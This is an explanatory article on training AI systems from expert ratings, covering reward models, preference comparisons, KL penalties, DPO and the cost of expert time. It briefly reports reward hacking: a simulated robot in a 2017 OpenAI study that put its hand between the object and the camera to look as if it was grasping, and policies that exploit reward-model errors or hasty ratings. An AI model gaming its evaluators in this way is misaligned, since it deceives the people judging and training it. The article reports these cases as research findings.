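# Training AI systems from expert ratings when expert time is scarce

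## Rating behaviour instead of demonstrating it

In learning from human judgements, an AI system acts, a person rates its behaviour, and training adjusts the system so that the person would rate its later behaviour higher. Engineers have used the method to teach robots to grasp objects and, on a far larger scale, to shape the answers of language models. It suits tasks for which nobody can write down a formula for success. Its main drawback is that it takes up the raters' time, which is scarce when only a physician or an engineer can tell good work from bad.

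The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The system is the *agent*. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses what to do in each situation, a *trajectory* is the record of one stretch of its behaviour, and the score for a trajectory is the *reward*. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward:

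$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu,\ \tau \sim p(\tau \mid s, \pi)}\,[R(\tau)]$$

Here $s$ is a situation the agent may meet, $\mu$ gives the frequency of each situation, $\tau$ is the trajectory the policy produces there, and $R(\tau)$ is its reward. *Policy search* changes the policy step by step to raise the average reward. In a video game, the running score can serve as $R$. Most useful tasks have no such score, so a person has to convey the goal some other way. That person is the *teacher*, or the *expert* where the judging needs specialist knowledge. A *judgement* is one answer from the teacher about the agent's behaviour, and a *query* is a request for one.

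For example, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, trained a robot arm with a five-fingered hand to pick up a small cardboard box weighted with 350 grams of metal. The robot worked without a camera, using only the forces at its fingertips. Each attempted grasp was a trajectory, and the policy set the hand's 15 joints. The teacher watched some of the attempts and rated each of those with a number between −1000 and 1000.

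For a language model that answers medical questions, the situation is the patient's question, the trajectory is the full response, and the teacher is a physician who reads it. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, checking whether each was accurate, clear, complete, suitably cautious and useful. OpenAI says this feedback directly informed its models' training. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* reports that more than 260 physicians provided more than 600,000 pieces of feedback over two years, or roughly 2,300 per physician.

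### Three ways to convey a goal

The teacher can program the reward. This demands that the teacher translate the goal into quantities the agent can measure, which is harder than it sounds. Daniel and colleagues tried it on the box. Their hand-written reward aimed at a certain total force across the fingers, and with it the robot learned to lift the box fairly reliably but did not keep it in its original orientation. With ratings, the robot learned a successful grasp in each of three trials, from 6, 12 and 27 queries. Both rewards used the same fingertip forces, so the information about orientation was there to be used. The teacher could see a tilted box at once and could not easily say which pattern of forces went with it. (The team called its own formula naive, so a more patient engineer might have done better.)

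OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports a similar comparison, in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. Writing a reward formula that combined backward rotation with height and two other terms took two hours. The robot trained on it did flip, but less elegantly than one that learned from about 900 human choices between pairs of short clips, which took a person less than an hour. The comparison covers only one task, and the method's own developers judged the elegance.

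In demonstration, the teacher performs the task, and the agent either copies the performance or uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward that would explain it. With a robot, the teacher usually guides the arm by hand or operates it remotely, so they have to be good at the task and at doing it through a machine. Daniel and colleagues give throwing a basketball as an example of a skill that is hard to demonstrate this way. *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback* (2016) likewise relies on feedback because demonstrations of a robot handing something to a person are difficult or tedious to obtain. Some robot bodies are so unlike a human one that nobody can demonstrate anything with them.

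Each demonstration conveys a lot. Daniel and colleagues compared demonstrations with ratings on a simulated arm that had to pass through set points in space. With two points, five demonstrations produced a policy that scored 994, against 971 from five ratings, but after ten interactions ratings led slightly, 998 to 996. With one point, ratings led from the start. The comparison counts a demonstration and a rating as one interaction each, however long each takes, so if anything it favours demonstrations. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whose essays are hosted on the website Arbital, also makes a safety argument for demonstrations in *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*. He argues that copying can communicate a very complex goal under few assumptions, and that an agent that copies badly is unlikely to end up pursuing a hostile goal.

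If the agent stays close to what the teacher did, the teacher's ability limits how well it can perform, and the teacher must first be able to do the task in much the same way. Inferring the underlying goal might let the agent go further, but Josiah Hanna of the University of Wisconsin–Madison lists four weaknesses of that approach in his lectures: the problem is ill-posed, the method assumes that the expert behaved optimally, it is indirect, and it has traditionally required solving a reinforcement learning problem at each iteration.

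Copying can also go wrong when the learner is less capable than the person it copies. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a person who stacks blocks. In 95% of trials the stack stands after about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% it collapses at the second block. A robot can stack the blocks too, but needs 10 seconds. It can also drop them exactly as the person does. A slow success matches nothing in the human record, since the person never takes 10 seconds, while a collapse matches one trial in twenty. The robot therefore imitates the person most closely by failing every time. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, gives the same result. From the robot's behaviour to the human's, it is $\ln(1/0.05) \approx 3$ for constant failure and infinite for any policy that sometimes succeeds slowly. Everybody would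 rather the robot succeeded slowly, though the human never does, and a teacher who watched both attempts would give the slow stack the higher mark.

A teacher who judges behaviour needs to recognise a good result, but does not have to produce or formalise one. Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015), in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, point out that even non-experts can indicate good grasps, while experts often design rewards that do not work in practice. The teacher also does not have to solve the credit assignment problem, which is identifying the earlier action that caused the outcome. Someone who sees the box slip need not know which of the 15 joints was at fault, because the search determines that.

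This approach assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike, Krueger and colleagues state this assumption in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, but they note that when the answer is a bare yes or no, checking it can take as much work as finding it. A physician who has to mark "malignant" as right or wrong, for example, must make the diagnosis herself. They argue that asking for an explanation along with the answer usually restores the advantage, because checking an explanation is easier than writing one. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) note in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that when a task is too complicated for a person to evaluate directly, neither judging nor demonstrating works.

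Rating is therefore the better choice for only some tasks. If a sensor or a game score already measures success, the teacher should program that measure as the reward. If the teacher can perform the task and the agent can copy the performance, a few demonstrations may be more useful than the same number of ratings. The medical answer is an intermediate case, because a physician can write a good one. Christiano's argument gives the less obvious reasons for rating the model's answers instead.

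### Why score the system's own answers

*Efficient feedback*, Christiano's Arbital essay on the problem, uses the example of training a system to answer questions. The common approach is to have people write answers to many questions and train the system on the question-answer pairs. This is efficient because the same database can train any number of models, just as one collection of labelled photographs can train many image classifiers.

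Its first defect is that it gives no credit to a good answer that differs from the human one. Suppose the physician wrote "See a doctor today if the pain comes back" and the system writes "Returning pain needs same-day medical attention." Judged strictly against the database, the system's answer gets no credit. To reduce this problem, Christiano considers rewarding similar answers or storing several acceptable answers per question, but he finds both remedies very incomplete and expects them to need a lot of adjustment for each subject. For example, a similarity measure that counts shared words would rate "Take this with food" and "Do not take this with food" as close, although they give opposite instructions.

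The database also forces the system to answer as a person would, though its abilities are unlike a person's, which is the same problem as in block stacking. The system may be clearest in stiff, formulaic prose that no human writer would choose. It may lack some piece of common sense and do best to admit it, but the database contains no examples of such admissions, because people do not write that they are unsure whether ice is cold. When the system can answer only part of a question, an openly incomplete answer may be the best available, and the human examples are of little help there either. In areas the system finds easy, the examples limit it to the standard of the people who wrote them.

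People also ask a machine clarifying questions that they would rarely ask each other, and when it makes a mistake, they explain in detail what it got wrong. A database of ordinary questions and answers will contain little of this, so a system trained on one would have to respond to messages very different from anything in its training data.

Ratings address all of these problems. Someone asks a question, the system answers, and the teacher scores the answer. The teacher can give a high score to a stiff but correct reply, or to a frank "I don't know" in place of a guess. The questions can come from real conversations with the system, mistakes included.

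Christiano argues for this without an experiment, and the strength of the argument depends on how much the system differs from the people it learns from. If a model could write exactly what the physician would have written in every case, copying her would do no harm. The more its strengths and weaknesses differ from hers, the more harm copying her answers does.

### Ratings go out of date

The drawback is that ratings are specific to the system whose behaviour was rated. A different model gives different answers, and so does the same model after another week of training. Christiano concludes that the teacher must keep supplying new feedback for as long as training goes on. This is because $J(\pi)$ is an average over the trajectories that the *current* policy produces. Once the policy has changed, old judgements may describe behaviour that no longer occurs and leave the new behaviour unrated.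 Judgements of what the current version does are called *on-policy feedback*.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on simulated robotics tasks and Atari games, and tested what happens when judgements are gathered only at the beginning of training. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. A program that knew the true score supplied the judgements, so careless human judging cannot explain the result. The judgements were sound but covered only the sort of play the agent had shown early on.

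The same problem arose by accident with the grasping robot. In the trial that needed 27 queries, a thumb joint failed partway through, so the hand could no longer reproduce the grasps that had earned good ratings. The search moved to a new kind of grasp, and the number of queries jumped because none of the earlier ratings covered grasps of that kind.

Some ratings stay useful longer than others, though. Daniel and colleagues reused the ratings from one of the box trials to teach the robot to pick up a wooden pestle, with no new queries, and it learned a robust grasp. The joint positions for a pestle are different, but the fingertip forces of a good grasp are similar, and the ratings were tied to those forces. This was a single trial with an object of comparable size, but it suggests that how specific ratings are to one system is a matter of degree, and that a rating stays useful as long as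 the agent keeps producing the kind of outcome the teacher rated.

### Feedback efficiency and fidelity

The first requirement is *feedback efficiency*, because a teacher who has to keep answering can give only so many answers. It measures how good a policy becomes for a given number of judgements or a given amount of the teacher's time. Christiano and colleagues point out that an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than any person could score. In their simulated backflip experiment, the agent accumulated about 70 hours of experience, and the human spent less than one hour judging it.

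The other requirement is *fidelity*, which is how closely the training signal agrees with what the teacher would say, on reflection, about the agent's current behaviour. Stale ratings lack fidelity because they describe earlier behaviour, and hasty ones lack it because the teacher hasn't reflected. The two requirements conflict because careful ratings take longer. Suppose a physician can skim a model's answer in ten seconds or check its claims and doses in ten minutes. In an hour, the physician can skim 360 answers or check 6. Most skims will miss a wrong dose in a fluent, confident answer, so the ratings will reflect how well the answer reads rather than whether it is good medicine, and a policy search that uses them will learn to be fluent and confident.

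In OpenAI's 2017 work, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to the rater to be holding the object. OpenAI fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to make depth easier to judge. Giving raters a better view can sometimes make their ratings more accurate without taking more of their time.

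Christiano proposes three ways to learn more from limited feedback. The first is to train a second model to predict the teacher's ratings and use its predictions to train the system, while both continue to learn. The second is active learning, in which the teacher rates only the cases whose ratings are likely to be most informative. The third is semi-supervised learning, in which the system learns from the ratings and also from labelled and unlabelled data that are already plentiful.

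## How a policy search guided by a teacher's judgements runs

A system that learns from a teacher's judgements goes round a cycle. Versions of the cycle differ in what the teacher sees and in what the computer does with the answers, but most of them follow the same six steps:

1. Act. The agent follows its current policy and records the trajectories.
2. Select behaviour. A program picks out the trajectories to show the teacher, often a small fraction of the total.
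3. Ask. The teacher scores the selected behaviour, compares it with other behaviour or corrects it.
4. Update the model of the teacher. A learning algorithm revises its estimate of what the teacher wants, using the new judgements and the earlier ones.
5. Improve the policy. The search changes the policy so that its behaviour scores higher on that estimate.
6. Repeat from step 1 with the new policy, until the teacher is satisfied or has no more time to give.

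In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag ran this cycle on an e-puck, a small wheeled robot that had to drive up to another robot with its lights on. A program reduced the e-puck's camera picture to 16 states: 15 combinations of distance and direction to the lights, and one for no lights in view. In each state the robot could stay still, go forward, go back, or turn left or right. It drove for 80 time steps. One of the researchers then touched its front sensors if the attempt was better than the best one so far, or its back sensors if it was worse, and put the robot back at the start. The robot used that one bit of feedback to revise its estimate of how much the researcher valued each state, then computed a promising policy and drove again. After five judgements, all five runs had a policy that reached the target.

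This robot had $5^{16}$ possible policies, about 150 billion, and five yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 32 cases. The rest of the information came from the team, who had defined the states by hand and given the robot a table of where each move leads. Once the estimate put a high value on being close to the lights, the robot could work out the route without help. (In one run the researcher made a mistake at the third judgement and preferred an attempt that spent much less time at the target. The policy got worse, then recovered one judgement later.)

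### How scores change a policy

With 16 states, the robot could compute the best policy for its current estimate outright. A neural network that controls a walking robot or writes text has thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the search has to improve them little by little. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy they define. Policy-gradient methods repeatedly take a small step in the direction that raises the average reward fastest, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha_t \nabla_\theta J(\theta_t)$, where $\alpha_t$ sets the size of the step. The difficulty lies in computing that direction, because the reward depends on a physical world or a person's opinion, and neither comes with a formula to differentiate. A standard identity gets round this:

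$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu,\ \tau \sim p(\tau \mid s, \pi_\theta)}\big[(R(\tau) - b(s))\,\nabla_\theta \log p(\tau \mid s, \pi_\theta)\big]$$

The agent tries several behaviours, and the update makes those that scored above a baseline $b(s)$ more probable and those below it less probable, in proportion to the difference. The baseline is usually an average score for the situation. Suppose a model writes four answers to a patient's question and they score 2, 5, 6 and 7. The average is 5, so the update pushes the first answer down with a weight of 3, leaves the second alone, and pushes the other two up with weights of 1 and 2. The calculation uses only the scores and the model's own probabilities.

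The method assigns credit crudely, making every sentence of the answer that scored 7 more probable, including a clumsy one. Only an average over many answers separates the sentences that raised the score from those that happened to be there. Policy gradients therefore need a very large number of scored trajectories, and each step requires new ones. A training run of 10,000 steps with 100 trajectories each needs a million scores, which would take a teacher about 2,800 hours at one score every ten seconds.

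### Judging every candidate

One way to limit the demand on the teacher's time is to keep the search small enough for the teacher to judge everything it tries. In interactive evolution, a program makes random variations of a policy, the teacher picks the ones they like, and the program then varies those. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred pictures this way, and Sørensen and colleagues bred computer players for Super Mario. The number of judgements is the number of candidates per generation times the number of generations, so fifteen candidates over forty generations require 600 judgements, or five hours of watching at 30 seconds each.

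Bayesian optimisation usually needs fewer trials. It suits controllers with a handful of settings, such as how hard a motor corrects an error. After every trial, a statistical model (usually a Gaussian process) predicts how good each untried combination of settings would be and how uncertain that prediction is. The program then tries the combination with the largest expected improvement over the best one so far. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) describes how Brochu and colleagues used this method to help people find a good visual rendering of a synthetic image. The user ranked each new picture against the earlier ones, and the aim was to find a good picture quickly rather than the best possible one.

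The Gaussian process is a rough model of the teacher's taste, but it works from the policy's settings and assumes that similar settings give similar results. Neural networks break that assumption because, as Akrour and colleagues point out, a small change in a network's weights can change the behaviour by any amount. A robot that now turns left at an obstacle instead of right may end up somewhere else. They also note that these Bayesian methods hardly scale to large continuous spaces, and even the small networks in their own experiments had 37 and 397 weights. Judging every candidate therefore makes sense when a policy has few settings, or when each trial is so slow and expensive that the teacher's time matters little by comparison.

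### A reward model between queries

The other way to save the teacher's time is to train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict the teacher's judgements, as Christiano proposes. The search uses the reward model to evaluate every trajectory, and the teacher sees only a few.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, developed an early version of this method for swarms of small robots. A swarm's goal applies to the whole group, so nobody can specify the reward for a single robot or demonstrate how it should behave among the others. An expert can still watch two attempts and say which was better. The team aimed to learn a good policy from a few dozen to a couple of hundred such rankings.

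A model can learn from so few answers only if it has a compact description of behaviour. Akrour and colleagues had the robot group its own sensor and motor readings into clusters and describe each attempt by the share of time it spent in each cluster. The predicted quality of an attempt was a weighted sum, $J_t(u) = \langle w_t, u \rangle$, where $u$ lists the shares of time and $w_t$ holds the weights that best fit the expert's rankings so far. Between queries to the expert, an evolutionary search generated batches of new policies, the robot ran them, and the weighted sum scored them. The expert saw only the highest-scoring attempt, so if the search ran 20 rounds of 10 policies, the expert would judge one attempt in 200.

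The method had two problems that later versions share. The first was that a cluster the robot has never visited has a weight of zero, so a search guided only by the estimate does not favour new behaviour. The team added a bonus for attempts that differed from those the expert had already seen, and made it grow after successes and shrink after failures. The second problem was how to start, because most random policies do nothing interesting and are hard to rank. The robot therefore started with two random policies, the one with the most varied behaviour and the one that differed most from it.

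*APRIL* replaced the bonus with a calculation of which new policy would be most useful to show. The expert compared each new attempt with the best one so far, which they had already seen, so each comparison required watching one attempt instead of two. On two simulated tasks, choosing drug doses for a cancer patient over 12 months and driving an underpowered car up a hill, the method needed about 15 comparisons to catch up with inverse reinforcement learning, which had started from a full expert demonstration. Akrour and colleagues also ran CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary search that needs one judgement for every attempt, but it never caught up within the number of attempts they tested. The results are averages over 101 runs, but a program played the expert. In the cancer task it always chose the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity, so its judgements were free of fatigue and inconsistency.

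Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, reduced what the expert has to watch from two complete attempts to two short clips, usually 10 time steps long, that began from the same state. They used no reward model. They assumed that the expert has an ideal policy in mind and prefers whichever clip is closer to what that policy would have done, and from the answers they computed how probable each candidate policy was. In the hill-climbing task, 50 well-chosen queries did as well as more than 500 random ones. Careful choice hardly helped in two of the four tasks. In one of these, a swinging two-link robot, 25 random queries were already enough. The method needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state. A program again stood in for the expert.

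Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) explain in *Programming by Feedback* that real teachers have trouble judging attempts early in a run, when all look equally bad, and late in a run, when all are so good that the teacher easily picks the wrong one. Inconsistent answers lead to uninformative attempts, which lead to more inconsistent answers. Their program therefore estimated both what the teacher wanted and how reliable the teacher was. It needed only a handful of judgements on simulated benchmarks and on Nao, a small humanoid robot.

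### The 2017 study

By the mid-2010s, researchers had a working loop for small policies that used features designed by hand or found by simple clustering. Christiano and colleagues applied the same approach to deep neural networks in 2017. They credit the 2012 and 2014 work of Akrour and colleagues for the basic method and Wilson's team for the way of asking the teacher for judgements. Their policy was a deep network trained by policy gradient, and their reward model was a second network that took as input either raw game images or the simulated robot's observations and actions.

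The system ran three processes in parallel. In one, the policy acted and a reinforcement learning algorithm updated it to raise the predicted reward. In another, a program cut pairs of clips from recent trajectories and sent them to a person to compare. In the third, the reward model trained on the comparisons collected so far. The processes didn't wait for each other, so the policy kept learning while the rater compared clips, and the predicted reward kept changing. The team chose policy-gradient methods partly because they work well when the reward changes.

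The clips lasted 1 to 2 seconds. The rater chose the better one, called a tie, or said they could not tell, in which case the system discarded the pair. Answers took 3 to 5 seconds on average. Christiano and colleagues estimated that showing whole trajectories, as Akrour and colleagues had done, would have taken about ten times as much human time per answer. Most raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. The team told them to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Before rating an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes.

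Judgements were collected fastest at the beginning. For the simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons showed the movements of an untrained network, and the rate of questions had halved after two million time steps. This gave the reward model a decent start and saved some of the comparisons for behaviour the policy had not yet learned. In the Atari games, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 answers so that new ones would carry enough weight. The team also covered the on-screen score and stopped episodes from ending when a robot fell over, because these cues could have revealed the goal.

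On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The team repeated the runs with a program that answered according to the true reward, and found that human answers were 50 to 100% as efficient as the program's. With 1,400 answers from the program, the agents did slightly better than agents that received the true reward directly. The team attributes this to the reward model giving credit for behaviour that usually comes before success, which makes the goal easier to find. On a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers worked better than the program's, apparently because the humans were instructed to prefer an upright robot.

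Atari took 5,500 human comparisons per game, and the results were more mixed. Two examples show how much depended on what a short clip reveals:

- In Qbert, a game of hopping across coloured blocks, the agent with human feedback failed to get past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.
- In Enduro, a racing game, a learner that explores at random seldom manages to overtake a car. Human raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and their agent did better than the one that learned from the true score.

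In most of the games, the program's answers worked about as well as human answers even when there were 40% fewer of them. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this may be due to human mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and the contractors' uneven working hours, which bunched the judgements around a few stages of training. The human results are less certain than the program's because each comes from a single run, while the program's curves are averages of three or five runs, and because the rater on two of the robot tasks was one of the researchers.

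The system also learned behaviour for which no reward existed. Besides the backflip, which took 900 comparisons, a two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800, and the Enduro car learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. Researchers on the team made these comparisons.

People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. In the Atari experiments, for example, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips make 275,000 time steps, about half a percent of the 50 million in a run. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 answers, or about five hours of work, cost about $36, against about $25 for a day of computing. The team concluded that further savings in human time would soon bring diminishing returns. That conclusion applies to raters who need no special knowledge. Five hours from a specialist paid $150 an hour would cost 30 times as much as the computing.

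### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues then ran ablations, repeating the experiments with single parts removed or replaced. The program supplied all the answers (700 for each robot task and about 5,500 for each game), so these tests compare algorithms and do not measure how people cope with different kinds of question.

The standard system trained three reward models, considered ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, and requested judgements on the pairs for which the three models' predictions differed most. Choosing pairs at random sometimes worked better. The team calls its selection rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how much each answer would improve the result. Wilson's team also found uneven gains, so whether selecting pairs helps depends on the task and the rule.

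On the robot tasks, single frames gave much worse results than clips for the same number of comparisons. The model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. Raters needed some time to understand even a very short clip, while above a certain length their time grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The team therefore looked for the shortest clip length at which this growth had begun, because shorter clips would have taught the model less without saving raters much time.

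The team also replaced comparisons with exact scores. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied a lot and a model that predicts scores has to get the size right. In the Atari games, where the system recorded only whether a reward was positive or negative, neither method was consistently better. The team had chosen comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. The rater in this test was a program, so the test could not measure that advantage, and the results probably understate the benefit of comparisons.

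Collecting all the judgements at the start was the most damaging change. It led the Pong agent to avoid losing points without scoring any.

### Keeping the policy near what the teacher judged

The 2017 system kept its judgements up to date by asking questions throughout training. If the teacher cannot keep up, the remaining option is to stop the policy from moving far from the behaviour that the teacher has judged. Language-model training usually does this with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure from the block-stacking example. The search then maximises

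$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu,\ \tau \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[\hat r(s, \tau)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi(\tau \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $\tau$ to prompt $s$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy, normally the model as it was before this stage of training. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective has a simple form, in which $Z(s)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one:

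$$\pi^*(\tau \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau \mid s)\, e^{\hat r(s, \tau)/\beta}$$

Training therefore reweights the responses the reference model would have written. With $\beta = 1$, a response that scores 2 points higher than an equally common one becomes about 7.4 times as likely. A response that the reference model writes a million times less often than another must score 13.8 points higher to become equally likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, 1.4 points is enough, so the policy can move much further from the reference model.

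The penalty helps because a reward model is most reliable on responses like those the teacher has judged. A high score on an unusual response is more likely to be wrong, and a search that looks only for high scores will find such errors. This is one cause of overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score rises while the teacher's rating stalls or falls. The penalty counts against a response in proportion to how unusual it is. It does nothing about errors on ordinary responses, such as a fluent answer with a wrong dose that the physician skimmed past.

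The penalty also depends on the choice of reference. With a human as the reference, the divergence was infinite for a block-stacking robot that sometimes succeeded slowly. It is finite if the reference is an earlier version of the same robot, which already succeeds slowly some of the time. The penalty keeps the policy near behaviour the teacher has judged only if the teacher judged responses from the reference model or a similar one. Otherwise, the policy can stay close to its reference and still produce responses unlike any the teacher has seen.

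### Training the policy directly on comparisons

Wilson's team had gone from comparisons to policies without a reward model, but for policies with at most 100 parameters. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University found a way to do so for language models, which they called direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It starts from the formula for $\pi^*$ above and solves it for the reward:

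$$\hat r(s, \tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(\tau \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s)$$

Any policy therefore implies a reward, which is high for the responses that the policy gives more often than the reference does. The term with $Z(s)$ is practically impossible to compute, since it sums over all possible responses. It is the same for every response to a prompt, though, so it cancels when the teacher compares two responses to the same prompt. If $\tau^+$ is the response the teacher preferred and $\tau^-$ the one they rejected, the loss is

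$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s, \tau^+, \tau^-)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau^+ \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau^- \mid s)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ converts a difference in reward into the probability that the teacher prefers the first response, under the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. Training lowers $L$ by gradient descent, as in ordinary supervised learning, without sampling and without a second network to train.

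When training starts, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on each pair is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one. The difference inside $\sigma$ is then $0.1 \times (\ln 2 + \ln 2) \approx 0.139$, and the loss falls to about 0.626. The loss falls by the same amount if the preferred response becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, because it depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. Training can therefore make both responses less likely and shift probability to responses that nobody compared.

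DPO needs no queries while it runs, so the number of judgements it uses is the size of its data set. However, each answer trains the policy on only two responses. A reward model applies what it learned from each answer to every new trajectory it scores, which is how 5,500 comparisons could guide 50 million steps of Atari play. A DPO run on a fixed set of comparisons also shares the Pong agent's weakness, since all the judgements predate the policy it produces. Developers can fix this by running DPO in rounds. The newest model writes the responses, the teacher compares them, and the next round of training uses those comparisons. Each round therefore needs a new set of judgements.

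### The loop on language models in 2025 and 2026

For a language model, the loop begins with a network that can already write competent text, which mostly avoids the problem of dull first attempts seen with the swarm robots. The model writes several responses to each of many prompts, and people or an AI judge (a language model that gives judgements in place of a person) compare or score some of them. The reward model is usually also a language model, with its last layer changed to produce a single number. Judgements tend to arrive in large batches, with a new reward model trained after each batch, whereas in 2017 they arrived in a continuous stream. OpenAI carries out the asking step on a very large scale when it collects physicians' reviews of its health answers.

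The policy update has become simpler. DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, with group relative policy optimisation. For each prompt, this method samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the spread of the scores. Apart from the division, this is the same calculation as in the example with four answers that scored 2, 5, 6 and 7. The group's average serves as the baseline, so the method does not need the separate network that earlier methods trained to estimate it.

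The source of the scores has changed more. DeepSeek used automatic checks of the answer for mathematics and programming, and reward models that represented human preferences for general helpfulness and harmlessness. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) likewise lists both preference rewards and verifier-based objectives among the later extensions of the subject, and recommends that readers interested in language models study policy gradients first. Where a program can check the answer, the loop needs no teacher. The argument for the KL penalty also weakens there, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on how closely it resembles the reference model's writing. DAPO, a training recipe for mathematical reasoning that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, omits the penalty.

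Developers also combine the designs in sequence. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open Olmo 3 reasoning models, released in November 2025, first on example answers, then with DPO on pairs of responses, and finally by reinforcement learning, with automatic checks wherever the answers allowed them. DPO makes efficient use of existing comparisons, and reinforcement learning then lets the model learn from its own current responses. Where no program can check the answer, a physician must still judge it, and the number of judgements the loop needs is a constraint.

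## Estimating how much expert time a project needs

The cost of expert judgements is mainly a product of four numbers, with some further costs added on:

$$C = N \times k \times \frac{m}{60} \times w \;+\; C_{\text{recruit}} + C_{\text{train}} + C_{\text{check}} + C_{\text{replay}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of items to judge, $k$ the number of experts who judge each item, $m$ the minutes each judgement takes, and $w$ the expert's hourly rate. The remaining terms cover recruiting experts, training them, checking their work and replaying the agent's behaviour for them. Without $w$, the product gives the number of expert hours, which can limit a project more than its budget does.

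$N$ is the number the designer can influence most, by making feedback more efficient, and also the hardest to know in advance. To estimate it, a designer can first run the training with a program answering in place of the expert, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, and count the answers needed. Their human answers were sometimes only half as efficient as the program's, so doubling the count would be prudent.

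How long each judgement takes depends partly on the length of the behaviour being rated, which the task largely fixes, and partly on the question and the display, which the designer chooses. The market sets the hourly rate, although a team can reserve specialists such as cardiologists for the items that need them. The team can also choose how many experts rate each item, and can vary that number between items.

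Recruitment and training costs grow with the number of experts, while the costs of checking judgements and replaying the AI's work grow with the number of judgements. Replaying a video clip costs almost nothing, but if an agent has spent an hour editing a company's accounts, someone may have to restore the files and software as the agent left them before an accountant can inspect the result. Checking includes confirming that the expert did the work. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, the recruitment company Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software, and it has caught some of them using AI to critique the AI.

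### Two worked examples

Suppose a rater compares 700 pairs of short clips and spends 4 seconds on each pair, about the pace of the 2017 experiments. That takes 2,800 seconds, or about 47 minutes. Even at $95 an hour, the comparisons would cost about $74.

If a specialist at the same assumed rate needs 10 minutes per judgement, each judgement costs $15.83. A set of 20,000 judgements then takes 3,333 hours and costs about $317,000. A set of 200,000 takes 33,333 hours, which is a year of full-time work for 17 specialists, and costs about $3.2 million. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time, excluding recruitment and the other added costs.

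| Plan | 20,000 items | 200,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| One expert, 10 minutes per judgement | $317,000 | $3.17 million |
| Second expert on every item | $633,000 | $6.33 million |
| Second expert on one item in ten | $348,000 | $3.48 million |
| Question shortened to 4 minutes | $127,000 | $1.27 million |
| Tenfold gain in feedback efficiency | $31,700 | $317,000 |

The shorter question is a real saving only if the expert can still answer it properly in 4 minutes. A tenfold gain in efficiency carries no such risk but is hard to get. Wilson's team got a tenfold gain in the hill-climbing task by choosing queries carefully, but this hardly helped in two other tasks.

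Fixed costs also limit the saving. If recruitment and training cost $50,000 regardless of the number of judgements, needing a tenth as many judgements reduces the smaller project's total from $367,000 to $82,000, a factor of 4.5.

### What specialists earn

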